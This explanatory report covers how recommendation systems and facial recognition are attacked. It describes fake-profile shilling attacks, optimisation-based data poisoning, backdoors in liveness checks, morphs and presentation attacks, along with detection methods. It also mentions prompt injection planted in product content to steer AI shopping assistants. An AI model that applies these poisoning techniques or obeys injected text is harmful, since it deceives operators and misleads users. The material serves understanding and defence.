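# How recommendation systems and facial recognition are manipulated

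## How the two systems decide and what counts as manipulation

Recommendation systems rank items (products, videos, posts) for each user from data on past behaviour and on the items themselves. Facial recognition systems compare images of faces to establish who somebody is. Shops, music services and social networks use recommendations, while phones, banks, border posts and police forces use facial recognition. The two technologies have separate research literatures and different attackers, who might be a seller with a poor product in the first case and a fraudster with somebody else's driving licence in the second. But both work in the same basic way, by turning each input into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar things get similar lists, and then comparing one list with another.

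Much of that input comes from strangers. Sellers write the product descriptions, anyone can open an account and click on items, and travellers show their own faces to the camera and, in many countries, supply their own passport photographs. Neither system could work without these contributions, and attackers exploit this dependence.

### From a click to a ranked list

A recommendation system starts from records of what users bought, watched, rated or skipped. Collaborative filtering, the classic method, recommends items to a user based on the behaviour of users with similar histories, so it needs no description of the items themselves. If people who watched two particular films also tend to watch a third, the system will recommend the third to a newcomer who has watched the first two.

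Current recommendation systems mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and items. During training, the software adjusts these numbers until the items people chose score higher for them than the items they passed over. In one common design, the two-tower model, one network computes the user's embedding and another computes the item's. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the score is the dot product of the two embeddings and the system returns the K items with the highest scores. The dot product is the total after multiplying the two lists position by position.

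For a user with the embedding (0.9, 0.2), item A, at (0.8, 0.1), scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Item B, at (0.3, 0.9), scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.45. The system therefore lists A above B.

The seller of item B can try to move its embedding towards the user's. At (0.7, 0.9), B would score 0.81 and overtake A. Misleading entries in the user's history could also shift the user's embedding. If they moved it to (0.4, 0.6), B would score 0.66 and A only 0.38. Doubling B's numbers to (0.6, 1.8) would also put B ahead, because it raises the score to 0.90 even though the proportions between the numbers stay the same. Some systems prevent this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, which gives the cosine similarity. On that measure A scores about 0.996 and B about 0.51, whether or not B's numbers are doubled. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a production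 system of this type, which recommends customer stories, product pages and learning material.

Scoring usually happens in two stages, because a catalogue can be far too large to run a slow model on every item for every visitor. The software computes the item embeddings in advance, uses a fast approximate search to find those nearest to the user's embedding, and passes this short list of items to the slower model for final ranking. To be recommended, an attacker's item has to make the short list and then rank high enough in the second stage.

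The "For You" feed on the social network X is an unusually well-documented example. X released the feed's code on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and published an updated version on May 15 (X, 2026). The software first fetches the user's history of likes, replies and shares. It then collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and uses dot products to find posts from the rest of the network. It removes duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with positive weights for actions such as likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The software reduces the scores of authors who appear repeatedly,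 sorts the posts, keeps the top K and then filters out spam, violence and deleted posts.

X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system. The system therefore judges relevance almost entirely from recorded behaviour, so anyone who can fabricate behaviour can manipulate its main input. Attackers can also exploit the negative weights, because a rival's post ranks lower if the model predicts that people will report it.

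Language models have changed what recommendation systems take as input more than how they compare embeddings. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes systems in which a language model computes both embeddings, but the score is still a dot product. The model's input can include an item's title, description and other details as text, so a seller's choice of words directly affects the item's embedding.

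### From a camera image to a match

In a face system, a camera first captures a picture. Detection software then finds the face in it, and alignment software rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an older face model, from 98.87 to 99.63 percent, removing about two thirds of the errors.

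Many systems also run a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It may detect signs of a print or a screen, or require the person to do something, such as turn their head. A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, and the software compares this with an embedding from a stored photograph to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system treats the two images as showing the same person.

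The system's owner sets that threshold to carry out a policy, as *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) stresses. Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, which tests face algorithms. The policy trades one kind of error against another. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Suppose that four same-person pairs score 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and four different-person pairs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.50 accepts every same-person pair, but also the different-person pair at 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.65 rejects that pair, but also the same-person pair at 0.55.

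How strict the threshold has to be depends on the task. Busch's *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* distinguishes verification from identification. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system makes a single comparison, such as between a traveller's face and their passport photograph. In identification, the system compares one face with many stored faces to find the most similar, as when police search a database of mugshots.

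The difference has large consequences for errors. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone unlocking system, with higher odds for twins, lookalike siblings and children under 13. A stranger who picks up a lost phone is therefore unlikely to unlock it. But at the same rate, searching a million faces for somebody who is not among them produces an average of one false match, because the software makes a million comparisons. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of stored faces. Here the chance is about 63 percent, because some searches return nobody while others return two or three people. An operator who wants a false match in only one search out of a thousand needs a false match rate of about one in a billion. NIST adds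 that the formula does not fit every product, because a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some of them keep the error rate steady as the database grows.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, and a person looks through them. Grother points out that such a search always produces candidates, even when the right person is not in the database, so the algorithm's own false alarm rate is 100 percent and the human reviewer has to reject the false matches.

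A quoted false match rate is also an average over very different pairs of people. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the measured rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on their region of birth. Image quality matters too. A face only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a different person. Nobody was trying to deceive the system in these cases. An attacker can choose whom to resemble and what the camera receives, so the false match rate for chance pairs is a poor guide to the odds that a deliberate attack will succeed.

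### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

The NIST (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 E2025, provides the most useful common vocabulary for describing attackers. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, among other things.

Two of its goals matter most here. An integrity violation makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the result that the attacker wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, and NIST includes under this heading the poisoning of a model so that it gets worse on everything. (The taxonomy also covers privacy attacks, which extract information about a model or its training data and leave its decisions alone.)

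Research on recommendation systems makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates system degradation, which worsens everyone's recommendations and would suit a competing platform, from targeted manipulation, which promotes or demotes particular items and would suit a seller. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Shao and Wu, 2026) distinguishes attacks aimed at all users from attacks aimed at one group, such as women. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) adds the goal of making a system less fair, which is neither promotion nor demotion.

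An attacker of a facial recognition system tries either to cause a match or to prevent one. An impostor tries to raise the similarity to somebody else's stored photograph, while a person hiding from a search tries to lower the similarity to their own. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023) distinguishes impostors who need to pass as a specific victim from those who can pass as anyone the system lets in, and who therefore have more faces to try.

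Integrity and availability don't fully capture usefulness, which from here on means what genuine users still get from the system, such as recommendations that suit them or a gate that opens for the right face. An attack can violate integrity while barely reducing usefulness. If a seller buys one place in everybody's top ten, the other nine recommendations may be as good as before, and when a bank's face check admits an impostor, the other customers notice nothing. Defences can protect integrity but reduce usefulness, as when a stricter match threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers. NIST finds inherent trade-offs between robustness and accuracy in all three leading defences against altered inputs.

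Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST explains that researchers study the white-box case mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can at most send it queries and observe the answers. Even so, NIST reports that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts to fool a classifier. The attacker can also train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, develop the attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the target.

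*IndirectAD* (2025) describes a fairly realistic attacker of this sort. The attacker does not know the recommendation algorithm and has only part of its data, because companies such as Amazon and Steam have made some of theirs public. That is enough to train a surrogate model. The attacker can only open new accounts, and aims to raise one item's hit ratio, which is the share of users whose top recommendations include the item. If the item reached 30 out of 10,000 users before the attack and 900 afterwards, the hit ratio rose from 0.3 to 9 percent.

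A gray-box attack falls between these extremes because the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. Attackers targeting X's feed are arguably in this position, since X has published its code and they can now study the design and run a small pre-trained version of the model.

An attacker's access determines which attacks are possible. NIST lists six attacker capabilities, and most attacks on these two systems rely on three of them: control over some of the training data, over the input at decision time, or over the model.

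An attacker who controls training data can use data poisoning, which means adding or altering that data to change the model's behaviour. A fake-profile attack poisons a recommendation system with invented users. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that acts only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker who controls the input at decision time can deceive the model without changing it. A presentation attack shows the camera a false face, such as a print, a screen or a mask. Video injection bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the face check. An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation so that a trained model gets it wrong, often with changes too small for people to see. NIST classes all deception at decision time as evasion. This includes the masks and deepfakes that were among more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second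 half of 2020. The single category is convenient for a general taxonomy, but it hides the practical difference that an adversarial example takes mathematics to make and a mask doesn't.

Attackers less often control the model itself. This happens when a company takes a model from a dishonest supplier, or when a model is trained on users' devices and some of those devices send back false updates.

The records that both systems keep for later comparison are a separate target for manipulation. These include a seller's description of an item in a shop and the photograph in a passport. An attacker who gets a false record accepted doesn't need to tamper with the model or the camera. The standard example in facial recognition is the morph, a photograph blended from two people's faces so that both people match it. Its counterpart in AI assistants that search for and recommend products is prompt injection,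 text placed in content so that a language model follows it as an instruction.

### Where manipulation begins

Manipulation means supplying input intended to make the system decide against its operator's purpose. Input includes clicks, accounts, texts, photographs, faces and model updates. It does not include breaking into a server and rewriting the scores. NIST likewise leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to ordinary cybersecurity. Because manipulation must be intentional, identical twins who unlock each other's phones by accident are not manipulating the system.

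Honest marketing is not manipulation. A company that advertises a good kettle hopes to see it rise in the recommendations, but the people who then buy it want a kettle. Their purchases reflect real demand, which the operator built the system to respond to. The company would be manipulating the system if it paid people to click on a kettle they had no interest in.

Fans who agree to stream one song are harder to classify. They are real people with real accounts, and they may love the song. Whether they are manipulating the system depends on why they press play. If the service treats plays as evidence that people want to listen, then plays made only to push the song up the rankings are manipulation, even though nobody has forged anything. But an enthusiast's log can look the same as a campaigner's, so an operator may be unable to apply the definition even where it is clear.

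Under the definition used here, hiding one's face from a camera is manipulation only if it causes the system to make a wrong decision. A scarf pulled right over the face does not count, because it leaves the system nothing to compare. If the system reports that it found no usable face, the report is correct, and a guard can ask the person to uncover. A realistic silicone mask does count, because the system finds a face, searches for it and wrongly decides that the wearer is not on the list. The research literature tends to draw this line less strictly. Maple and colleagues count sunglasses and fake beards worn to avoid recognition among the attacks, though sunglasses are harder to classify under the definition used here because they hide only part of a face.

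This definition judges manipulation against the operator's purpose, which may be bad, so it doesn't settle who is in the right. A dissident in a mask manipulates a police camera, and people who cloak their photographs before posting them manipulate face systems by making them learn the wrong features. The definition also favors operators in what it excludes. A shop that ranks its own products first, at its customers' expense, is not manipulating its system, because the system is doing what the shop wants.

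The table below sorts the attack classes by system and point of entry, but some attacks fit more than one category. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to plant the rule during training and show the trigger later. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) applies this technique to the liveness check instead of the face matching. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a single attack that evades face matching, morph detection and the liveness check together, with a success rate of up to 32.75 percent. The researchers measured this at a false match rate of 5 percent, which is 50,000 times looser than Apple's claim for Face ID, so the result is weak evidence that the attack would unlock a phone, though it is still good evidence that the classes overlap.

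| Point of entry | Recommendation systems | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fake-profile attacks, with profiles written by rule or computed by optimisation; coordinated activity by real accounts | Data poisoning and backdoors, in the face matching or the liveness check; cloaked photographs |
| Stored records | Altered item descriptions and pictures; planted sources and prompt injection aimed at AI assistants | Morphs in identity documents |
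| Fresh input at decision time | Coordinated clicks, plays and reports that change a live ranking | Presentation attacks; video injection; adversarial examples |
| The model | False updates from users' devices; a tampered model from a supplier | A tampered model from a supplier |

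## Fake profiles and ratings

Researchers often call the fake-profile attack shilling, after the shill, an accomplice who poses as a satisfied customer. The attacker only has to open new accounts and rate items, because collaborative filtering treats every account's history as evidence of taste.

### The parts of a fake profile

Researchers divide a system's items into four groups according to how a fake profile treats them. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, and the profile gives it the highest or lowest possible rating. Filler items, usually a random sample, give the profile enough ratings to resemble those of genuine users. Selected items are ones the attacker deliberately chooses, such as famous films, to link the profile to a particular audience. The profile leaves all other items unrated. The attack size is the number of fake users, often expressed as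 a percentage of genuine users.

The classic attacks differ mainly in how they rate the selected and filler items. The table describes the versions that promote an item, so the target always gets the top rating.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings scattered around the average for the whole system | The overall average and spread of ratings |
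| Average | None | Ratings scattered around each item's own average | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, with top ratings | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that a chosen audience likes, with top ratings | Lowest rating | What that audience likes |
| Love/hate | None | Lowest rating | Almost nothing |

The average attack requires knowing items' average ratings, which are often public. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, point out that MovieLens, the film recommendation site their research group runs, gave out each film's average rating, as did the Internet Movie Database. The bandwagon attack requires even less information, because the attacker only needs to know which films sold well, and anyone can find that out. Most people have rated a few blockbusters, so a fake profile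 full of them overlaps with many users' rating histories.

All five attacks follow fixed rules and take little computing power. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust Recommendation* that profiles that follow a single rule tend to be imprecise and easy to detect.

### How fake neighbours change a rating

User-based filtering, an early form of collaborative filtering, predicts a user's rating of an item from the ratings of the most similar users, known as neighbours. In the simplest version, the prediction is an average of the neighbours' ratings, weighted by similarity. Suppose that ten genuine neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5, have given a film 2 out of 5. The system predicts a 2. Five fake users with a similarity of 0.8 then rate the film 5, and the prediction becomes

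(10 × 0.5 × 2 + 5 × 0.8 × 5) / (10 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8) = 30 / 9 = 3.33.

The fake users make up a third of the neighbours but have four ninths of the weight, because their filler ratings make them appear more similar to this user than the genuine neighbours do. If the system used only the ten nearest neighbours, the fakes would also displace five genuine ones, and the prediction would rise to 3.85.

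Prediction shift is the prediction after the attack minus the prediction before it, here 3.33 − 2 = 1.33. Researchers usually average it over many users and target items. Hit ratio is closer to what a seller wants, because it counts only appearances in users' top recommendations. A large average shift can leave those recommendations unchanged for every user. If the last film on a user's top-ten list has a predicted rating of 4.5, a film that rises from 2 to 3.33 stays off the list. Another film might get onto it by rising from 4.4 to 4.6, a shift of only 0.2.

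Prediction shift still matters on sites that display the predicted rating. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people shifted their film ratings towards the prediction the site showed them, even when researchers had manipulated it. Genuine users may therefore add to the effect of fake profiles.

### The founding experiments

In 2002, researchers were comparing recommendation algorithms mainly on accuracy. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, argued that researchers should also measure robustness, the ability to predict well from noisy data, including data that malicious users supply. They also described and tested several attack strategies. Lam and Riedl report that this group's early attacks on user-based filtering succeeded in both raising and lowering predictions. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, then found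 that attacks could succeed with very little knowledge of the ratings.

Attackers do much better when they know the algorithm. Later tests used a public MovieLens data set of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. Each attack added about 19 fake profiles, equal to 2 percent of the users, and each profile rated 100 films. The average attack put the target film in the top ten for 3 percent of users. A version that rated only popular films, with ratings chosen to exploit the similarity formula, did so for 65 percent.

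Lam and Riedl ran the most detailed of the early experiments, using 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films with between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. The largest attack added 1.3 percent to the number of users. They attacked both user-based filtering and item-based filtering, which compares items instead of people. They counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40, because site logs showed that the median user stopped looking after about 40 films. Before the attacks, the average list contained 0.57 target films under user-based filtering and 0.24 under item-based filtering. The table gives the results of promotion with 100 fake users. Its last column is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

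| Algorithm | Attack | Average prediction shift | Target films in a user's top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | About 10 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | About 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | About 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | About 0.5 |

In the item-based results, the average attack shifted predictions nearly seven times as far as the random attack but put fewer target films on people's lists, so which attack was more effective depends on the measure.

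The attacks barely changed ordinary accuracy figures. Across all 24 experiments, the mean absolute error (the average gap between predicted and actual ratings) never rose by more than 0.023 of a point. Yet in the strongest attack, the target films filled more than a quarter of each user's top 40, though a seller promoting a single film could fill only one place. An operator watching only the mean error might conclude that little had happened.

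New and obscure films were the easiest to promote under user-based filtering. The number of ratings a film already had accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in how much the largest average attack improved its place in recommendations. This is a problem for operators because sellers most want to promote newly released products. Lam and Riedl suggest giving new items initial ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

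The experiment was unrealistic in that each fake user rated every film on the site. Lam and Riedl did this because the algorithms discount the similarity between users who have few films in common, but they acknowledge that an operator could easily spot such accounts by their number of ratings. Their results are good evidence that a small group of fake users can steer user-based filtering, but weaker evidence that the group would avoid detection long enough to profit.

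### Why item-based filtering resisted better

In item-based filtering, the system predicts a user's rating of a target film from that user's ratings of similar films. Suppose the user gave 4 to a film with a similarity of 0.6 to the target and 2 to another with a similarity of 0.2. The prediction is (0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 3.5. A fake user's 5 for the target is not part of this average, so the attacker can only change the similarities. As long as the system uses these two films, no such change can raise the prediction above 4. Changing the similarities is also slow when thousands of genuine users have rated the same films.

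Lam and Riedl repeated some of their experiments on user-based filtering with 500 neighbours instead of 20. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall. An internal reviewer had suggested that user-based filtering did badly only because, with just 20 neighbours, a few fakes could crowd out the genuine ones.

The segment attack exploits a weakness of item-based filtering. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues studied attacks on such systems in their 2005 paper, *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. A segment attack makes the target look similar to films that a chosen audience already loves, so that the audience's high ratings of those films carry over to it. To reach horror fans, the fake profiles give top ratings to the target and to films such as *Psycho* and *The Shining*, and the lowest rating to the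 fillers. The contrast strengthens the apparent link between the target and the horror films. Among those fans, a segment attack the size of 1 percent of the user base achieved a hit ratio of about 30 percent. An average attack on all users had to be the size of 10 percent of the user base to achieve roughly the same ratio.

The attacker loses little by reaching a narrower audience, because people who dislike horror would be unlikely to buy the film anyway and might complain about the recommendation.

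### Demoting a rival's item

Demotion works less predictably than promotion. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, 100 average-attack profiles cut the number of target films in people's top-40 lists by 75 percent under user-based filtering and 71 percent under item-based filtering. But most of these films rarely appeared on the lists before the attack, so demotion is mainly useful against items that the system already recommends widely.

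The random attack backfired against item-based filtering. When 100 fake users gave the target films the lowest rating, those films appeared in people's top 40 more than three times as often as before. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, but in small examples they found that the same attack could raise an item for some users and lower it for others.

The love/hate attack is the clearest example of an attack that demotes items well but promotes them poorly. The attacker demotes an item by having each fake profile give it the lowest rating and the filler items the highest. In later tests on MovieLens data, this was the most effective demotion attack against user-based filtering, shifting predictions almost twice as much as the average attack. The reversed version, which promotes an item, did worse than even the random attack. Low ratings are scarce in the film data, which probably helps explain why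 a few can have such a large effect.

### Finding the fake users

*Shilling attacks against recommender systems* (Gunes, Kaleli, Bilge and colleagues, 2014) surveys a decade of work on attacks, detection and more robust algorithms. Most detection methods look for traces of the rule used to generate the fake profiles.

Rating deviation is the most direct clue. A fake user who gives 5 to a film with an average of 2 stands out, and under the random attack the filler ratings look odd as well, because they take no account of which films people like. One scoring formula measures how badly a user's ratings fit the general pattern:

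Σ(rating − item average − user average + overall average)² / Σ(rating − user average)².

If three films have average ratings of 2, 3 and 4, a user who rates them 2, 3 and 5 broadly agrees with everyone else and has a disagreement score of 0.14. A user who rates them 5, 3 and 3 has a score of 3.25. Software can rank all users by this score, find the item on which the highest scorers deviate most, and treat it as the probable target of the fake ratings. But a genuine user with unusual taste can also get a high score.

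Similarity between profiles is a second sign of an attack, because an attacker has to create many accounts that all favour the same target. One method splits a user's neighbours into two clusters and compares their average ratings of the item. If the averages are far enough apart, the software discards the cluster whose ratings vary less. If the genuine ratings in the earlier example had varied around 2 instead of all being equal, the software would remove the five fake users with their identical 5s, and the prediction would fall back to about 2. But five genuine users who loved the film would look much the same. In tests on a system that nobody had attacked, the filter made recommendations worse, raising the mean absolute error by around 10 percent.

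Principal component analysis extends the search for similar profiles to the whole system at once. It summarises a large table of data by finding a few directions that account for most of the variation. The software treats each user as a variable and calculates the covariance of every pair, a measure of how much their ratings rise and fall together. It then looks for a group whose covariances have an unusually large sum. The ratings in such a group are so similar that removing these users would lose little information, as would be expected if the same rule had generated their profiles.

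The method did very well in published tests, even against a mixture of random, average and bandwagon profiles. However, someone has to tell the software how many users to remove, and the researchers gave it the true number of fake users. A real operator would have to guess, leaving fake users in place if the number is too low and removing genuine customers' ratings if it is too high.

Researchers have also trained classifiers on profiles labelled as genuine or fake. When an average attack added fake profiles equal to 1 percent of the user base, the best classifiers found nearly all of them, and deleting the profiles they flagged raised the mean absolute error by less than 0.05 of a point. This was a favourable test because the training examples came from the same kind of attack.

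### Profiles that look real

Attackers can respond by removing the traces that detectors look for. Genuine users do not choose films at random, so one modified average attack chooses its filler films only from the most popular ones. This evades detectors that look for an unnatural choice of films. Researchers then built statistical models that could catch the modified attack, and attackers and researchers have continued to respond to each other's methods.

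Attackers can disguise a fake profile further by copying a real one. In one experiment, researchers copied the profiles of influential real users and changed only the ratings of the target item. Almost every rating in such a profile reflects a real person's taste, so neither the choice of films nor the general pattern of ratings reveals that it is fake. The researchers could copy from the full data set, which an outside attacker usually lacks. CopyAttack (2021), one of the methods that Cheng and colleagues list, avoids this problem by copying profiles from another service that has some of the same items.

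Software can also generate profiles that imitate real ones. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that use generative adversarial networks. One neural network produces fake profiles while a second learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. Training the two against each other improves both, so the attacker in effect refines the profiles against a detector before using them. Other attacks choose the ratings by optimisation or use a language model to write the profile. The paper adds that older rule-based attacks are still used and have proved effective despite their simplicity.

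Whether attackers copy profiles or generate them, their accounts still have to favour the target item, so a detector can monitor the item instead of judging each user. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) proposes this for systems that learn an embedding for every user and item. False ratings shift the target's embedding, and the method looks for such shifts, considering rating deviations and the characteristics of the users involved. It is unsupervised, so it needs no labelled examples of fake users.

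That is a practical advantage because, as Cheng and colleagues note, data containing known fake users is not readily available from real production systems. This is one reason researchers generate attacks themselves. Most of the detection results above come from experiments in which researchers added fake profiles to public film ratings and counted all the existing users as genuine, though some of them may have been fake. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens member was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site. They searched hard for suspicious ratings and found none, but without labels they could not tell whether the site had no fake ratings or the attackers had been careful enough to avoid detection.

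## Fake data computed by optimisation

Rule-based profiles, such as those used in average and bandwagon attacks, do not change with the recommendation algorithm. Since about 2016, researchers have also used optimisation to tailor profiles to a given recommendation model. With a limited number of fake accounts, they calculate which items each account should rate or click on so that the model recommends the target item to as many people as possible.

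### The two-level problem

Let R be the table of genuine interactions, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and let F be the same kind of table for the fake users. The attacker wants to

maximise H(θ*(F)) over all permitted F, where θ*(F) = argmin over θ of L(θ; R, F).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, such as its user and item embeddings. L is the training loss, the error that the operator's software minimises when it fits the model, and "argmin" means the value of θ that makes L smallest. So θ*(F) is the model trained on the real and fake data together, and H is the target item's hit ratio among genuine users under that model. F can have at most m rows, one per fake user, and at most k interactions in each row. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses F, and the operator's training then determines θ*.

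The limit on k keeps the fake users from standing out. Xie and colleagues, who developed sharpness-aware poisoning, set this limit to the average number of items per genuine user. They found that extra interactions strengthened the attack up to a point and then weakened it.

An attacker can't find the exact solution in practice. Changing one fake click changes the training data, so the attacker must retrain the model to measure the effect, and there are far too many combinations to try. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, 60 fake users could each choose 38 of 3,232 films, which allows more than 10^5,000 different sets of profiles.

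Optimisation software usually follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes improve the result fastest. Here there is no usable gradient, because clicks come in whole numbers and the hit ratio changes only when the target enters or leaves a user's list. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, add that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The published attacks therefore all use approximations.

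### How researchers approximated it from 2016 to 2021

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) worked out the gradient for matrix factorisation, which learns user and item embeddings whose dot products reproduce the known ratings. To measure the worst case, they assumed the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the data. Their program starts with random fake ratings and trains the model. It then calculates how a small change in each fake rating would affect the attacker's goal, adjusts the ratings, limits them to the permitted range and trains again.

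The hard part is calculating how a rating affects a model that has yet to learn from it. Li and colleagues use the fact that at the end of training the loss can fall no further, which gives equations linking the embeddings to the ratings. If each embedding were a single number, an item's embedding v would be

v = Σ(rating × u) / (λ + Σu²),

where the sums run over everyone who rated the item, u is each rater's embedding, and λ is a constant that keeps embeddings small. With the users' embeddings held fixed, raising a fake user's rating by one point raises v by that user's u divided by (λ + Σu²). If λ and every u equal 1, the shift is 1/11 for an item with 10 raters but 1/1,001 for an item with 1,000. An item's existing ratings thus act as a kind of ballast.

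Li and colleagues also let the attacker balance promoting an item against limiting changes to all other predictions, to leave fewer traces. But their program chose each fake user's items at random and optimised only the ratings.

Fang and colleagues aimed directly at the top-N list. They let ratings take any value during the calculation and rounded them at the end. They also replaced the hit ratio with a smooth penalty, which for each item on a user's list is

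g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b)),

where x is that item's predicted rating minus the target's and b controls how sharply the penalty changes. With b = 1, an item predicted at 4.5 gives a penalty of 0.62 while the target is at 4.0, and 0.43 once the target reaches 4.8. The program can therefore tell that it is making progress before the target enters any list.

To save effort, they optimised for only the genuine users with the most influence on predictions for the target. They found these users with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's predictions would change if one rating were missing. The estimate uses the slope and curvature of the training loss, so it needs no retraining. On data from the review site Yelp, fake users equal to 0.5 percent of the user base put a randomly chosen target on the lists of 150 times as many people. The starting number was probably tiny, so the multiple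 is a poor guide to how many people saw the item. A classifier trained to spot fake users missed a large fraction of them.

An attacker who cannot see the target model has to do these calculations on a surrogate. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that this can work, because fake users designed against systems that compare neighbours also affected a neural model and a matrix factorisation model. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of attacks on deep-learning systems. Its attack outperformed existing ones on three datasets, even with a detector in place.

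Attackers can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require gradients or surrogate models. A program tries a series of fake interactions, observes the resulting recommendations, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that increased the target's exposure. *IndirectAD* cites PoisonRec, published in 2020, as an attack of this kind. But the program gets feedback only when the real system learns from the fake data and shows the result. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* that attackers rarely get such feedback in practice.

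### Promotion through an easier item

*IndirectAD* reports that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1 percent of the user base, or 10,000 on a site with a million users. The paper's attack is designed to work with 500 to 1,000. It promotes the target through a trigger item, a second item that the intended audience is more likely to accept. For example, if fake users buy both an obscure novel and a thriller that is easy to recommend to thriller fans, the model learns to associate the two, and the novel rises in the recommendations along with the thriller.

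The attacker first trains a surrogate on half of a public dataset. The program then briefly tries to promote each candidate item and picks the one that responds best as the trigger. Finally, it optimises the fake profiles for both items at once, minimising

α × (target's loss) + (1 − α) × (trigger's loss),

with α normally set to 0.5. Testing all 20,679 books in one dataset took about 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and preserved 95 percent of the effect.

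The experiments used data on Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens films. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and purchases, and the targets were WRMF and two neural models. The main comparison was with RevAdv, a 2020 attack that refined the gradient calculation. On the book data, five fake users raised the target's top-20 hit ratio from zero to 0.38 percent among a group of readers with similar tastes, and ten fake users, or 0.1 percent, raised it to 1.14 percent. RevAdv left it at zero with ten fake users.

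These percentages represent very few people. The results for this group are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that it had 1,050 members and that the ten fake users reached 12 of them. That is still a good result for ten accounts if a seller can repeat it on a larger scale.

The advantage over RevAdv also varies between the paper's experiments. With randomly chosen target users on the book data, the main comparison gives 0.40 percent for IndirectAD and zero for RevAdv. A later test of detectability, again with random target users, gives 0.74 and 0.31 percent. With half as many fake users, the figures are 0.19 and 0.15 percent, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On MovieLens, three fake users raised the hit ratio under one neural model from 6.41 to 6.72 percent. That gain could easily be chance, because the same model scored 7.04 percent with no attack in a second set of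 runs.

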